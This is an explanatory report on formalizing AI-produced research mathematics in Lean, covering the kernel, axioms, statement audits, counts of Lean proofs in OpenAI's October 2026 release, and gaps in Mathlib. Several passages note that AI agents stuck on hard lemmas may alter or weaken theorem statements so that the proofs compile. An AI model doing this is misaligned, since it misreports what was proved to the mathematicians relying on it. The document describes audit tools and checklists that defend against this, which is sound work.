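# Can formal proof checking keep up with AI-produced research mathematics?

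## What must happen before a computer can check a research proof?

Mathematicians normally accept a new theorem after other mathematicians have read the proof and found nothing wrong with it. This review is slow. In June 1993 Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Two months into the review, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took Wiles about a year to repair. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, which describes how the company's AI model Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in August 2026, uses the episode to show how much labour it takes to trust a hard result.

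AI systems now write research proofs in bulk, and *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) warns that without changes in policy and culture, these proofs could accumulate faster than anyone can verify them. One possible solution is to check them with a proof assistant, a program that mechanically tests each logical step. But a proof assistant cannot work from a paper, so somebody first has to rewrite the theorem, its definitions and the whole argument as code. Mathematicians call this formalization, or autoformalization when an AI system does it from ordinary mathematical prose. Nearly all the difficulty is in this step, and it is an open question whether it can be done as fast as AI systems find new theorems.

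### What Lean checks

Lean is the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians. It doubles as a general-purpose programming language, as Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* point out, and a theorem in it looks like a piece of a program. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, start their readers on the inequality between the geometric and the arithmetic mean. With the names changed, it looks like this:

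```
theorem am_gm (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x) (hy : 0 ≤ y) :
    √(x * y) ≤ (x + y) / 2 := by
  sorry
```

The brackets introduce two real numbers, x and y, and the hypotheses that neither is negative. The conclusion follows the colon, and the proof follows `:=`. Here the keyword `sorry` marks a gap where the proof should be. A finished proof contains no `sorry`, but Lean accepts this file with a warning, so people and AI agents can state a theorem long before they can prove it and build on it in the meantime.

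Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the object has that type. Users rarely write these objects by hand. They write tactics, short commands such as "simplify" or "argue by induction on n", which build the object. The kernel, a small separate part of Lean, then checks the finished object and accepts or rejects it. *What is the kernel?* explains that, because of this split, users have to trust only the small program that checks the proof, not the large, convenient ones that built it. It therefore does not matter whether a professor, a buggy tactic or a guessing language model produced the proof. The kernel can also have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports a short spike in kernel bugs in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them, and the standard precaution is to run several independently written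 checkers on the same proof.

A formal proof also rests on axioms, and Lean has three standard ones. `propext` makes two propositions equal when each implies the other. `Classical.choice`, Lean's form of the axiom of choice, picks an element from any nonempty type, and `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal in a quotient. Mathematicians routinely use all three. But Lean also lets anyone declare a new axiom, even a false one, and prove theorems from it. When a proof contains `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing argument, Lean fills the gap with an axiom named `sorryAx`. According to Lean's reference manual, the double blue check mark in the editor, the usual sign of success, appears beside a theorem even when a lemma it depends on ends in `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals the gap because it lists every axiom a theorem uses, directly or through other results.

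Nobody writes a formal proof from the axioms alone; in Lean, people build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems with more than two million lines of human-reviewed code. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that Mathlib covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial part of graduate mathematics and selected research topics. While a paper can draw on a century of literature with one citation, a formal proof can cite only results that somebody has already formalized. Much of current research relies on results that nobody has formalized yet.

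### The path from paper to checked proof

First, every notion in the theorem needs a Lean definition, either from Mathlib or newly written. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a project in mathematical physics, told its AI agents to search Mathlib by name and by type, and then the community's discussions and the literature, before writing any new definition. Lean gives the least protection against mistakes in new definitions, because a definition has no proof that could fail. A wrong definition still compiles if its types fit.

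Next comes the headline theorem, the main result the paper announces, as a formal statement still without a proof. It is often only a line or two long, and it is easy to get wrong. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who runs the Xena blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Up to the choice of letters, it is this:

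```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, k ≥ 3 → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

The Lean statement is that for all natural numbers x, y, z and k, if k is at least 3, then xᵏ + yᵏ is not equal to zᵏ. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem and it compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The fix is to require x, y and z to be nonzero, as the *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* does for exponent 3. Mathlib's version also rules out only nontrivial solutions.

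Here Lean compiled a statement, which shows only that the statement is well formed. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* makes the same point with 2 + 2 = 5, which anyone can define and name in Lean without proving it. Buzzard's slip would show up quickly, because the kernel won't accept a proof of a false statement. A slip that makes the statement trivially true is worse. If the author had required both k ≥ 3 and k < 3, the statement would be true simply because no such k exists, and the kernel would accept a trivial proof.

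Once the goal is in place, the formalizer breaks the argument into a dependency graph, which Lean users often call a blueprint. Each node is a lemma or definition, and arrows show which results use which. The tensor network project's instructions were to start from the main theorem and work backward, with one well-defined fact per node, small enough not to take weeks and large enough not to clutter the graph. For example, one node of the right size in the Fermat blueprint states that if Fermat's Last Theorem has a counterexample, it has one whose exponent is a prime p ≥ 5. This holds because any exponent above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, so a counterexample for that exponent gives one for 4 or for the prime, and separate proofs rule out exponents 3 and 4.

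The graph matters more when many AI agents share the work. Anthropic's early attempts to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem broke down because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The successful run used *Prove2Me* (2026), a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University that stores each theorem statement as a node, keeps statements and proofs in separate files, and lets agents look up what to prove next. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the goal. Claude agents wrote the rest of the statements, and other agents usually checked that each one was true before anyone worked on it. These checks caught several false statements early, which would have wasted the work done on them and on everything that depended on them.

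Then each node needs a proof. An agent writes a candidate, compiles it, reads the error messages and tries again, and it has to supply the steps that a human author skips as obvious. An agent stuck on a hard node may change the statement instead of proving it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), a formalization from quantum complexity theory, includes an audit checklist that mostly addresses this problem. The checklist separates a faithful statement whose proof still ends in `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, from an unfaithful one, where the Lean version has extra hypotheses, altered quantifiers or a weaker conclusion. It also separates out "conditional helpers", lemmas that are useful but are not the theorem in the paper. If a conditional workaround has no mathematical value of its own, the checklist recommends leaving `sorry` in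 the faithful theorem instead.

Once the gaps are closed, somebody other than the author should compile the whole project. The Lean community's guide calls for a full repository, which fixes the versions of Lean and Mathlib, and for a check that the build includes the file with the main theorem. Compiling a big project can be difficult. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the Fermat code, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

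Once a proof compiles, the next step is to check which axioms it uses, which Lean's `#print axioms` command lists. Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately deceptive ones, so for code from an AI system it recommends a further check with a tool called comparator. The person requesting the check writes a "challenge" file containing the theorem's statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the AI system submits its proof in another file. Comparator confirms that the two statements agree exactly, including every definition they depend on, that the kernel accepts the proof, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. In the Fermat run, comparator confirmed that Claude's theorem matched the statement in Mathlib.

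Comparator cannot check whether the challenge file contains the right statement, so a person has to do a statement audit, which means comparing the formal statement and every definition it depends on with the paper. The lemmas in between need no audit if the only question is whether the main theorem is true, because the kernel has already checked that they lead to it. Fermat's Last Theorem was therefore unusually easy to audit, despite its difficult proof, since its statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, and Mathlib's maintainers had checked it long before. The statement of a new AI result will rarely be in Mathlib already, and its definitions may also be new.

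Audits find errors that compilation misses. *Paper2Lean* (2026) ran 20 optimization papers through an automatic pipeline and got code that compiled with no `sorry`, but reviewers judged only 473 of 494 declarations faithful before corrections. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) therefore moves part of the audit to the start. It checks the paper's wording for ambiguity and errors before any Lean is written, and it involves the author because only the author knows what a statement should say.

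### Two tasks with one name

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two jobs that are both called "autoformalization". In the narrower one, which one might call proof-only translation, the theorem has already been stated correctly in Lean and comes with a written proof. The AI system succeeds if it produces any Lean proof that compiles with no `sorry` and no extra axioms. In whole-text translation, the system must translate every definition, statement and proof in a paper or book and preserve the meaning of each.

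Their smallest example is the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is non-negative whenever x ≥ −1. They gave a GPT-6 model a proof that factors p as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1, while p(0) = 1. The model instead used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is visibly non-negative for x ≥ −1, and returned a valid Lean proof. That proof establishes the theorem, even though the written proof is still wrong. In another test, the written proof was correct but unnecessarily diagonalized a symmetric matrix to show that the trace of its square is non-negative. The model's Lean proof summed the squares of the entries instead.

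I would not call either outcome a failure if the question is whether the theorem is true.

Proof-only translation is enough for that purpose if the formal statement is sound, but not for a reader who wants to rely on the paper's lemmas or learn its method, because the Lean proof need not follow the written one.

Other writers divide the work slightly differently. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, from a 2026 university course, distinguishes translating a statement from finding its proof. Taylor uses "semi-autoformalization" for a middle arrangement, in which a person guides the definitions and statements and the AI system writes the rest. Checking a research paper rarely involves only one of these tasks. *Turing Agent* (2026) notes that verifying a real paper takes much more than proving an isolated theorem whose formal statement is already supplied. Success rates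 are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which task they measure.

### Four ways to measure keeping pace

The simplest measure of whether formal checking is keeping up is the share of AI-produced results in a given period whose main theorem has a complete formal proof. The measure needs to specify the main theorem because Buzzard found papers in OpenAI's October 2026 release whose accompanying Lean code does not state it. This share can fall while the number of checked theorems rises, if the total number of results grows faster.

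The delay between a paper and its formal proof used to be years. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, recalls that Peter Scholze proposed the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a check of one of his own theorems, in December 2020 and that the team finished in July 2022; the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing took ten years. AI systems can now eliminate this delay by writing in Lean from the start. Breitner recounts that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 was itself Lean code, so the community could run its checkers on it immediately. Famous problems attract that kind of effort, so the delay for ordinary papers is a better measure of whether formal checking can keep up.

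The cost per result includes the AI system's tokens (the units of text that providers bill for), computing time and hours of human work. This cost is hard to assign to a single result because the first paper formalized in a neglected area may need new definitions that the next ten can reuse, but only if the code is fit for reuse. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) doubt that much of the recent machine-written code is reusable.

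The last measure is the share of formal statements that a person has audited. More computing power does not directly raise this share, and without such audits the first measure is easy to inflate, because an AI system can prove many theorems that differ slightly from the ones in the papers. Auditing takes little work compared with writing proofs. Liehr and colleagues stress that learning to read Lean takes far less time than learning to write it. Taylor, who says he was probably the worst student in his Lean course, found that about ten hours of class were enough for him to check confidently that the formal versions of his papers were correct.

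## How much AI-produced mathematics is formally checked today?

In the largest release of AI-produced mathematics so far, about a third of the papers come with a formal proof of their headline theorem. The release, which OpenAI published on 6 October 2026, contains 722 papers on 372 open problems, all written by an unreleased internal model. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the papers cover roughly one in eleven. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000.

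Readers have to rely mostly on the Lean code. Avigad and colleagues, who are experienced formalizers, call most of the written proofs impenetrable. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs.

### Why the counts disagree

Published counts of the formal proofs range from 22% to 45%, and most of the spread seems to come from people counting different things. OpenAI's announcement gives no number. It mentions Lean versions of "many" proofs and promises more. A French news article, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), has 162 papers whose main result Lean has checked. Two days later, Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%. On 12 November Buzzard wrote on Xena that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, and further down the same post he gave the number of theorems with Lean code as 290. But 45%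 of 722 is 325. Here is each count worked out against both possible totals:

| Count | If the total is 722 papers | If the total is 372 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Actu Alt Plus, 8 October: 162 main results | 22% | 44% |
| Leech and colleagues, 10 October: 42% with a complete proof | 303 papers | 156 problems |
| Xena, 12 November: about 45% with some Lean code | 325 papers | 167 problems |
| Xena, 12 November: 290 theorems with Lean code | 40% | 78% |

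The first three counts nearly agree when measured against the 372 problems, at 162, 156 and 167. Measured against the 722 papers, they are far apart, and OpenAI would have had to formalize about 140 papers between 8 and 10 October to get from the first count to the second. The 290 only makes sense as a number of papers, because 290 problems would be 78% of the total and nobody reports a share near that. Most likely, OpenAI supplied Lean code for about 160 problems, and this code goes with 290 papers. That is consistent with the release's average of just under two papers per problem. If so, Actu Alt Plus and Buzzard both treated a count of problems as a count of papers.

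The layout of the release makes that mistake easy. OpenAI groups the papers into families, one for each problem. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the website of the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, puts a single Lean badge on each family that has a formalization. Family 102 is about the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain optimization problems. It has one badge and at least four papers, including separate ones on two standard graph problems, Max-Cut and Vertex Cover. The badge doesn't show which of the papers the Lean code covers.

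OpenAI said it would keep adding formalizations to the repository, so additions could also explain part of the discrepancy. They can't explain the gap between the 45% and the 290, because both figures appear in the same post.

Of the 290, Buzzard found about 38 whose Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. That leaves about 252 papers, or 35% of the 722. Counting by problem gives a higher figure, 42% to 44%, but a problem can have a badge because of one paper while the others in its family have no formal proof. For someone who wants to rely on a particular paper, 35% is the better figure.

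The share of papers with both a formal proof and a completed statement audit is below 35%, but nobody has published a figure for it. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard reported that for many of the papers people still hadn't done basic tests such as comparing the statements and compiling the code, though he had no reason to expect failures. Avigad and colleagues, however, write that many of the pairs of text and code diverge, some subtly and some significantly.

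### Papers with partial cover

Buzzard uses Paper 194 as an example of a paper whose Lean code does not prove its main result. Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in every dimension and characteristic and for every residue field. The multiplicity of a local ring R is a whole number e(R) that, in geometry, measures how singular a shape is at a point. Lech conjectured that e(R) ≤ e(S) whenever S is a flat local extension of R.

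The Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper rather than the conjecture. Buzzard calls that impressive in its own right, but the conjecture still depends on the written argument. The corollary's formal statement is in a folder of challenge files for comparator, so comparator could accept this proof even though the main theorem is missing from the Lean code.

Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI released what it had while some formalizations were still incomplete. If so, many of the 38 are unfinished work, and some of the 432 papers with no Lean code may be too. The lack of a formal proof in October does not mean that OpenAI's systems tried to write one and failed.

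A headline theorem may also not fully solve the problem it is listed under. By Leech and colleagues' tally, OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions of special cases for another 27%. A complete Lean proof counts towards the 35% whether it covers the full problem or only a special case.

Some papers also depend on others in the same release, so an error in a paper without Lean code can invalidate proofs in papers that rely on it. For example, the 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers concludes that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof uses new theorems from two other papers in the release, one about elliptic curves and one about modularity at the prime 2. Leech and colleagues listed both theorems as unconfirmed.

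### The withdrawn papers

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers less than 24 hours after posting them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Buzzard attributes all three withdrawals to a sign error, and none of the three papers had Lean code. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for mathematics at the frontier.

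The withdrawals are too few to prove that Lean works, even though Lean had checked none of the withdrawn papers. If 290 papers have Lean code, the other 432, or 60% of the release, do not. Three papers picked at random would all lack Lean code about one time in five (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22). The three withdrawn papers also share an error, so they are closer to one random pick than to three, and a single random paper would lack Lean code 60% of the time.

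A better reason to expect fewer errors in the formalized papers is that a wrong sign usually produces a step that the kernel rejects. According to the repository's own notes, some of the unformalized results "could have issues". Three withdrawals out of 432 is well under 1%, but the true error rate could be much higher, because this counts only the errors that people found within days, in papers that few people can follow.

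### Whether the gaps follow the library

If missing library coverage holds formalization back, the papers without Lean code should cluster in the fields that Mathlib covers worst. The published totals by field don't settle this because they count results, not Lean proofs. Actu Alt Plus counts 17 fields, led by theoretical computer science with 40 families, combinatorics with 37, and algebraic and complex geometry with 36. The Fortnow catalogue lists 73 papers in the computer science families and 50 in the combinatorics families. Testing the explanation would require going through the badges field by field and checking which papers each badge covers.

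One example of how the library could matter is the release's 199-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function control how the prime numbers are spaced, and the full Riemann hypothesis places all the nontrivial zeros on the line where the real part is 1/2. The quasi-Riemann paper proves that none has a real part above 7/8. Earlier results had excluded only a narrowing sliver at the edge of the region where these zeros could lie. The Lean statement takes up only nine lines because Mathlib already defines the zeta function, and Leech and colleagues see little room in the statement for a misleading definition. They also link to an outsider's replication of the check.

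These conditions are about as favourable as they get, since the theorem is famous and Mathlib already includes the object it concerns. The case is also unusual because OpenAI has said that the result did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it took far more than three hours of computing. The attention OpenAI gave the problem may therefore have contributed as much to the Lean proof as Mathlib did.

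### The famous results

Formal proofs of the autumn's most famous AI results were released with the papers or within days of them. OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem came with a Lean formalization. It shows that, in the equations of fluid flow, speed can become infinite in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Avigad and colleagues have little doubt about the result, although they find most of the written proof incomprehensible.

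In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a proof of blow-up with no outside force. Terence Tao notes in "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity..." (November 2026) that the proof has a computer-checkable version. Later that month, OpenAI settled how many operations the Fourier transform needs in the standard linear-circuit model, about n√(log n) for n data points. Andreas Maier reports in "The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims..." (December 2026) that this result has a machine-checked Lean proof.

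The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out before the paper, reversing the usual order. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, Alpöge, working with Claude, had the result on Monday 16 November and released it on Friday 20 November as a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, roughly eight times the length of Mathlib. The code proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a stronger theorem. Claude's attempts at a version for human readers came to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge chose not to publish them, and mathematicians are still waiting for a paper.

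| Result | Released | Formal proof of the headline theorem | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blow-up, with an outside force | September | Yes, in Lean | None |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | 6 October | Yes, in Lean | At most 10 days from the date on the paper |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up, no outside force | 20 November | Yes | At most 10 days |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Yes, in Lean | None; the Lean proof came first |
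| Fourier transform, exact bound | 24 November | Yes, in Lean | Under two weeks |

The upper limits in the last column come from the dates when people first reported the formal proofs, so the actual delays may be zero. Even ten days is much shorter than the 19 months the Liquid Tensor Experiment took.

The papers in the October release that still lack Lean code have gone without it for longer. Buzzard's post appeared 37 days after the release, so if his figure of 290 was up to date, 432 papers had by then gone more than five weeks without any. No one can tell how much longer they will lack it.

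Some of that backlog may never need formal checking. The generalized Riemann hypothesis implies the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, so the November proof established the October theorem a second time, 45 days later. The Fourier result similarly improved on an October paper in which OpenAI's model had reduced the number of operations to just below the long-standing n log n. When AI systems strengthen their own theorems this quickly, one formal proof of the strongest version can cover the theorems in several papers, though it would leave the older papers' own arguments unchecked.

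### Which way the sample leans

Every result in the table has a formal proof, compared with 35% of the October papers. Three of the five results came from OpenAI, which also produced all the October papers, so the difference is probably due in large part to how much effort each result gets. According to Quanta Magazine, a simple prompt produced almost all of the October results, while Alpöge steered Claude through repeated attempts at the Riemann hypothesis. Laboratories also have a strong reason to formalize famous theorems first, because people will doubt the claims and a Lean proof resolves most of those doubts within a few days. The table therefore shows what is possible when a laboratory really wants a formal proof, but it is a poor guide to whether an ordinary paper gets formally checked.

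The October release is closer to ordinary output, but it too probably overstates how much AI-produced mathematics has a formal proof. OpenAI chose what to publish, and it can use far more computing power to write Lean than a university department or a lone mathematician with a subscription. Many of the AI-assisted proofs from departments and individuals will have no Lean code. However, if Buzzard is right that OpenAI published before its formalizations were finished, the share for these 722 papers will rise without any improvement in the technology.

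noze's company blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes OpenAI's previous batch, ten results released in August 2026 with a Lean proof for each. One file listed twelve main statements, each with the name of its Lean declaration, its location and the axioms it used. Someone auditing the statements could therefore read those twelve instead of 249 pages. The file listed the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents had done the reviewing.

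Between August and October, the number of headline theorems with Lean proofs rose from twelve to about 252, while the share with Lean proofs fell from all of them to about a third. We would expect this if AI systems are getting faster at writing formal proofs and even faster at writing papers. But two releases from one company are weak evidence of a trend, and the August results may have been the easiest to formalize.

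There is less evidence from outside the laboratories. In *Beyond the Library*, a project based largely at the University of Maryland, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to formalize the main theorems of seven research papers and had human experts check the results. Five of the papers came from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and two were OpenAI manuscripts. Because the team chose the papers, the project doesn't provide a share that can be compared with the 35%. It shows that people outside OpenAI can formalize some of the company's results. The team also found a gap in the published proof of one of the STOC papers, which shows that human refereeing, the standard that formal checking is supposed to match, also lets errors through.

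Only two of the seven formal proofs, both of STOC papers, are complete in the sense that they use no axioms beyond Lean's own. The other five, including those of both OpenAI manuscripts, take well-known theorems from earlier work as axioms. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues defend this as reasonable, since a referee checks a paper's own argument and seldom re-proves the results it cites. They suggest that formal proofs of the cited theorems could later replace the axioms, paper by paper, once a person has confirmed that the statements match.

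Assuming known theorems as axioms is a sensible way to divide the work, but it changes what counts as checked. Such a proof establishes only that the new theorem follows from the known ones as the team wrote them down. If one of those statements is slightly too strong, the new theorem may be false. A count that includes these proofs will be higher than one that excludes them, especially in fields where the standard theorems are not yet in any formal library.

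## What is missing from Mathlib, and what does a missing definition cost?

Someone formalizing a paper can assume a missing theorem as an axiom and carry on, as Soltani Moakhar and colleagues did for several of their seven papers. A missing definition is harder to get around, because without it nobody can state the theorem in Lean. Definitions needed for frontier research are still often missing. By August 2026, Kevin Buzzard's team had written Lean statements, without proofs, for around 20% of the papers published since 2020 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most prestigious journals. Getting close to 100% looks formidable, according to Xena's *The Annals Challenge* (2026).

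### Which areas are thin

The most useful map of the gaps comes from the same team. In February 2026 Buzzard told the Lean community's chat forum that he and his colleagues had gone through about 250 recent *Annals* papers and written down every definition that Mathlib lacked. He had hoped that a few objects would keep coming up, so that his postdocs could start with those. But nothing came up as many as 20 times, and many objects came up a few times each. Buzzard posted a list of about 100 that he thought would cover most *Annals* papers of the decade. The discussion that followed, Commelin, Kudryashov and Buzzard (2026), in *O(1000) definitions for Annals*, added several more, mostly from graph theory. Here is a selection, sorted by area:

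| Area | Examples of what Mathlib lacked in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Algebraic geometry (shapes given by polynomial equations) | Abelian varieties, Jacobians, Chern classes, moduli spaces of curves, algebraic stacks |
| Number theory | Automorphic representations, Shimura varieties, Selmer groups, the L-function of an elliptic curve |
| Differential and symplectic geometry | Ricci curvature, de Rham cohomology, Kähler manifolds, contact geometry |
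| Topology | Knots, mapping class groups, K-theory |
| Graph theory | Flows, cuts, edge colourings, dominating sets |
| Probability and mathematical physics | The Ising model, the Boltzmann equation, parts of the theory of Markov chains |

Buzzard's team has since closed some of these gaps by adding many definitions to Mathlib, but others are still open. In November, Mathlib had no cycle class map, a basic tool of algebraic geometry, and lacked most of the sporadic simple groups.

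Mathlib's coverage is much stronger in the older parts of algebra, analysis and number theory. Min, He and colleagues (*Theory-Level Autoformalization*, 2026) point out that an AI-assisted proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem was possible largely because Mathlib already had the complex and harmonic analysis it needed. They name numerical analysis as an area where a formalizer would have to build most of the theory first.

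Some of the material missing from Mathlib is elementary. Kim Morrison, one of the Lean developers in the forum discussion, called it embarrassing that Mathlib had no usable material on knots. Several of the missing graph theory definitions are taught to undergraduates. Mathlib also lacked the Jordan curve theorem, which says that a closed loop that doesn't cross itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. The package *jordan_pick*, listed in Lean's online index, Reservoir, contains proofs of this theorem and two other classical theorems absent from Mathlib.

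Estimates of how many definitions are left to write vary widely. Buzzard estimated under 1,000 "key definitions", while Johan Commelin guessed at least ten times as many. Joseph Myers thought 10,000 more likely for mathematics as a whole, since combinatorialists publish less in general journals like the *Annals*. He argued that covering modern mathematics would take over 100 graduate textbooks, each with over 100 definitions of its own.

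Much of this disagreement is about what to count. Buzzard counted the objects that appear in main theorems, but defining each of those requires defining others first. His example is a cuspidal automorphic representation, which appears in the statement of a recent *Annals* theorem. Its definition needs automorphic representations, which need automorphic forms, which need reductive groups, which need unipotent subgroups, and so on. Some items on the list take only a line or two to define, but Robin Carlier estimated that another, a modern version of K-theory, is a hundred or more nontrivial definitions away from Mathlib.

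Mathlib's own statistics, which listed 124,201 definitions in February, don't help much here. If only 1,000 were missing, Mathlib would be 99% complete, but Commelin's impression was that it was 10% complete or less.

### Libraries outside Mathlib

Material missing from Mathlib may already be formalized in another library. The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* lists CSLib for the core theory of computer science, Optlib for optimization, and Physlib, which is meant to be for physics what Mathlib is for mathematics. People in smaller fields have started libraries too. Taylor describes one for Banach lattices, a topic in functional analysis, which his colleague David Muñoz-Lahoz began after learning that AI systems could now write Lean. Within two months, it contained the field's core theory. That is encouraging, though Muñoz-Lahoz is an expert in the field and had already formalized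 its most fundamental theorem by hand.

Economics and computation, the study of auctions, matching markets and voting rules, has two independent libraries, both named EconCSLib. Garg (2026) describes the larger one, in which AI agents formalize whole papers and move definitions that look reusable into shared files. By July it had 986,391 lines of Lean, including 76,470 lines of shared code on probability and random processes. It had 20 finished papers, 14 of them Garg's own.

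Four more papers were only partly done because they needed material that neither EconCSLib nor any other library had. Two required results from computational complexity, the theory of how much computation problems require. One required Poisson processes (a model of events arriving at random) with stopping times, and one required a convergence proof for a standard optimization algorithm. Garg is waiting for the complexity theory in another library, CSLib, to mature before he finishes several papers.

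The other EconCSLib, by Bei and colleagues, is developed more slowly. A human expert in Lean writes the main definitions and statements, and an AI system helps with proofs. In Garg's workflow, people check only a short file for each paper that lists its definitions and theorem statements, and nobody systematically reviews the shared code underneath. This saves a lot of reading, but a reviewer who reads only the short file can miss an error in a shared definition that the paper's statements use.

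### Why definitions are harder than lemmas

One of the papers that Soltani Moakhar and colleagues formalized, by Huy Tuan Pham, shows how a single wrong symbol in a definition can ruin a theorem. It is about families of finite sets. A family F is "p-small" if one can choose a collection C of sets that covers F cheaply. "Covers" means that every set in F contains at least one member of C. "Cheaply" means that the total cost is at most 1/2, where a set with k elements costs pᵏ. In Lean, a simplified version looks like this:

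```
def IsSmall {X : Type} (F : Set (Finset X)) (p : ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∃ C : Finset (Finset X),
    (∀ S ∈ F, ∃ W ∈ C, W ⊆ S) ∧ (∑ W ∈ C, p ^ W.card) ≤ 1 / 2
```

Suppose an AI system writes ≥ in place of the final ≤. The definition still compiles, but now every family is small. Let C contain only the empty set. Every set contains the empty set, so C covers F, and its cost is p⁰ = 1, which is at least 1/2. Pham's main theorem concludes that certain families are small. With the wrong definition, the kernel would accept a proof of that theorem only a few lines long.

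A wrong lemma does much less harm than a wrong definition, because somebody notices it. If the lemma is false, the kernel rejects every attempted proof. If it is true but too weak, the proof of the main theorem fails at the step that uses it.

A definition is also nearly useless without lemmas about it. Mathlib's definition of a group is short, but the group theory around it fills a top-level folder of the library. David Holmes found it very easy to define an abelian scheme, the general form of an abelian variety. He found it much harder to prove that its group operation is commutative, a fact that textbooks establish early and papers on abelian varieties use without comment.

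The Liquid Tensor Experiment gives an idea of how much time a missing definition can add to a formalization. Peter Scholze's theorem was about Ext groups, an algebraic construction that the Lean library did not have at the time. According to Buzzard (2025), the written proof took under ten lines to reduce the theorem to a claim about undergraduate-level objects, then another eight pages to prove that claim. The team formalized the eight pages in six months but took over a year to formalize the reduction.

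Sometimes nobody can write a definition until somebody has proved a theorem. Geometers routinely treat a smooth shape given by polynomial equations over the complex numbers as a manifold, a space that looks flat at small scale. Defining that manifold in Lean requires a proof that the shape looks flat near each point, which takes the implicit function theorem or something like it. Buzzard told the forum that this one definition would take a lot of work.

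Whoever writes a definition also has to decide how general to make it, and that choice constrains everyone who builds on it. Under Mathlib's definition, a manifold has the same dimension everywhere, whereas in algebraic geometry a curve and a separate surface can together count as one object. Anyone who connects the two theories therefore has to restrict the algebraic side to shapes of a single dimension. Yury Kudryashov, who was adding de Rham cohomology to Mathlib, expected to have to generalize existing definitions as well as write new ones.

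Many concepts also have several equivalent definitions, and mathematicians switch between them freely in conversation. A knot can be defined as a smooth loop in space, where two loops count as the same knot if one can be deformed into the other. It can also be defined as a diagram on a grid, with a list of permitted moves. Lean needs one official definition and a proof that the others agree with it. Morrison called the proof connecting these two definitions of a knot a big project. Until somebody writes it, a paper that uses grid diagrams can't use results from a library built on loops.

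### Two statements and what they rest on

The Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, is about smooth shapes defined by polynomial equations over the complex numbers. Each shape has cohomology groups, which record its holes in each dimension. Some elements of these groups come from smaller shapes inside the large one that are also defined by polynomials. The conjecture is that every element of a certain type is a combination, with rational coefficients, of elements that come from these smaller shapes.

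Mathlib lacks the cycle class map, the rule that takes a smaller shape to its element, along with other objects in the conjecture's statement. In November 2026 somebody proposed a Lean version for Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of formally stated open problems that also aims to highlight definitions Mathlib needs. Buzzard reported on Xena that the statement depended on over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. By comparison, the statement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis took nine lines.

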